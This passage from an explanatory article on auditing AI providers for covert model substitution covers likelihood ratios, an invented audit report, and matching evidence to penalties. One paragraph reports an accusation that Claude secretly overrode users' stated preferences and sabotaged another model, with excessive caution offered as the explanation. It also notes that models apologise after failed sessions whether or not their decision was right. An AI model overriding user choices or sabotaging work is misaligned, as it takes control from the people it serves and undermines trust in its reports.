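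A dishonest provider might try to stay in the indeterminate range by blocking test accounts, changing its settings during the audit or refusing to name its hardware. A contract can deal with this by making the provider pay for the next test and by treating repeated obstruction as a breach in itself. The auditor still shouldn't record obstruction as proof of substitution.

### What a fair accusation discloses

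An accused provider can respond only if it can repeat the calculation behind the accusation. In this invented report, the auditor uses the earlier type of audit, which counts atypical answers among 200, and suspects the provider of sending 10% of its requests to a cheaper model. A provider doing this would give ten atypical answers on average.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claimed configuration | The named model with 16-bit weights, temperature 0.7 and no added system prompt, as advertised on the day of the test |
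| Honest calibration set | 60 batches of 200 answers, covering four GPU types and five permitted configurations, which average between two and three atypical answers |
| Threshold and when it was fixed | Ten atypical answers; the auditor published a hash of the rule before the confirmation |
| False accusation rate | At most 0.11% for any configuration in the set |
| Number of tests | 100 endpoints screened, seven confirmed, one above the threshold, no other metric tried |
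| Result | 11 atypical answers |
| Estimated size of the deviation | 11% of requests substituted, with a 95% interval from 4 to 24% |
| Likelihood ratio | 515 for 10% substitution |

The likelihood ratio uses the honest configuration that fits the result best, here one that averages three atypical answers. Against a configuration that averages two, the ratio would be about 16,000, 30 times as high. Readers can use the number of tests to correct for the other checks. If all seven endpoints in the confirmation were honest, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 0.8%, compared with 0.11% for a single endpoint.

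The size estimate assumes that the auditor has identified the substitute. Otherwise the report can give only a lower bound. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calculates this bound by assuming that every substituted answer is atypical, which here gives (11 − 3)/(200 − 3), or about 4% of requests.

The report should also include the raw answers, with their dates and the provider's reply. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* covers a public accusation that lacked some of this. The head of a dating company published records for his claim that Claude had secretly overridden users' stated preferences, but not for his claim that it had sabotaged another of the company's models. Anthropic could offer excessive caution as a general explanation, but outsiders could not check the second claim. A confession from the model would not have helped, because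 a model nearly always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was right, as the founder Drew Breunig pointed out during the dispute.

### Matching the evidence to the consequence

A test result can justify one consequence but not another, because consequences differ in who is harmed by a mistake and in what the accuser has to show.

| Consequence | What the accuser has to show | Suitable evidence |
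|---|---|---|
| Ending a contract | The service did not meet the agreed specification | A confirmation with new data, using a reference and margin written into the contract |
| Confiscating a deposit automatically | One operation broke a fixed rule | Re-execution of that operation from agreed inputs, with an error that correct arithmetic cannot produce |
| Naming a company in public | The service differed from the public claim, and the accuser has ruled out innocent causes it can test for | Every stage, a second reference, published data and the company's reply |

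**Ending a contract.** The customer doesn't have to prove intent, because a service with a wrong template fails the specification just as a swapped model does. If wrongly ending the contract is about as bad as staying with a cheating provider, and the prior is 1%, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 99. The invented report's ratio of 515 is enough. A fair contract would also give the provider time to fix a bug.

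**Confiscating a deposit.** No person reviews the case before the penalty, and the checks are frequent. An honest operator that goes through 10,000 checks a year, each with a false accusation rate of 0.05%, would lose its deposit about five times a year. *TAO*'s worst-case bound suits this purpose because hardware and libraries that follow the standard rules of floating-point arithmetic can't exceed it. *TAO* leaves closer cases to a committee, which applies tighter empirical thresholds that a new type of GPU could exceed without any tampering. A party that misses a deadline in a dispute also loses the round, so an operator could lose its deposit because of a network failure even if its work was correct. The rules should therefore allow an appeal before the money is taken.

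**Naming a company.** With the earlier cost ratio of 10 and a 1% prior, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 990, so the confirmation alone falls short. A flag from the screen has a ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18, and the two stages together reach about 9,300 if they don't share a faulty reference. Even then, this supports only the claim that the service differed from what the company advertised. A fault can reduce a provider's computing work and look like cost-cutting, as happened when Azure ignored requests for high reasoning effort. To call the difference fraud, an accuser needs other evidence, such as internal messages or a deliberately set configuration.

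Publishing measurements without alleging a motive can be enough to get a fault repaired. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published the chart that showed Azure at 80% without accusing anyone. Five days after Willison first wrote about the chart, Azure and Groq, another provider on it, had both risen to 93.3%. Amazon, which had still not explained its result, had fallen from 83.3% to 80%.
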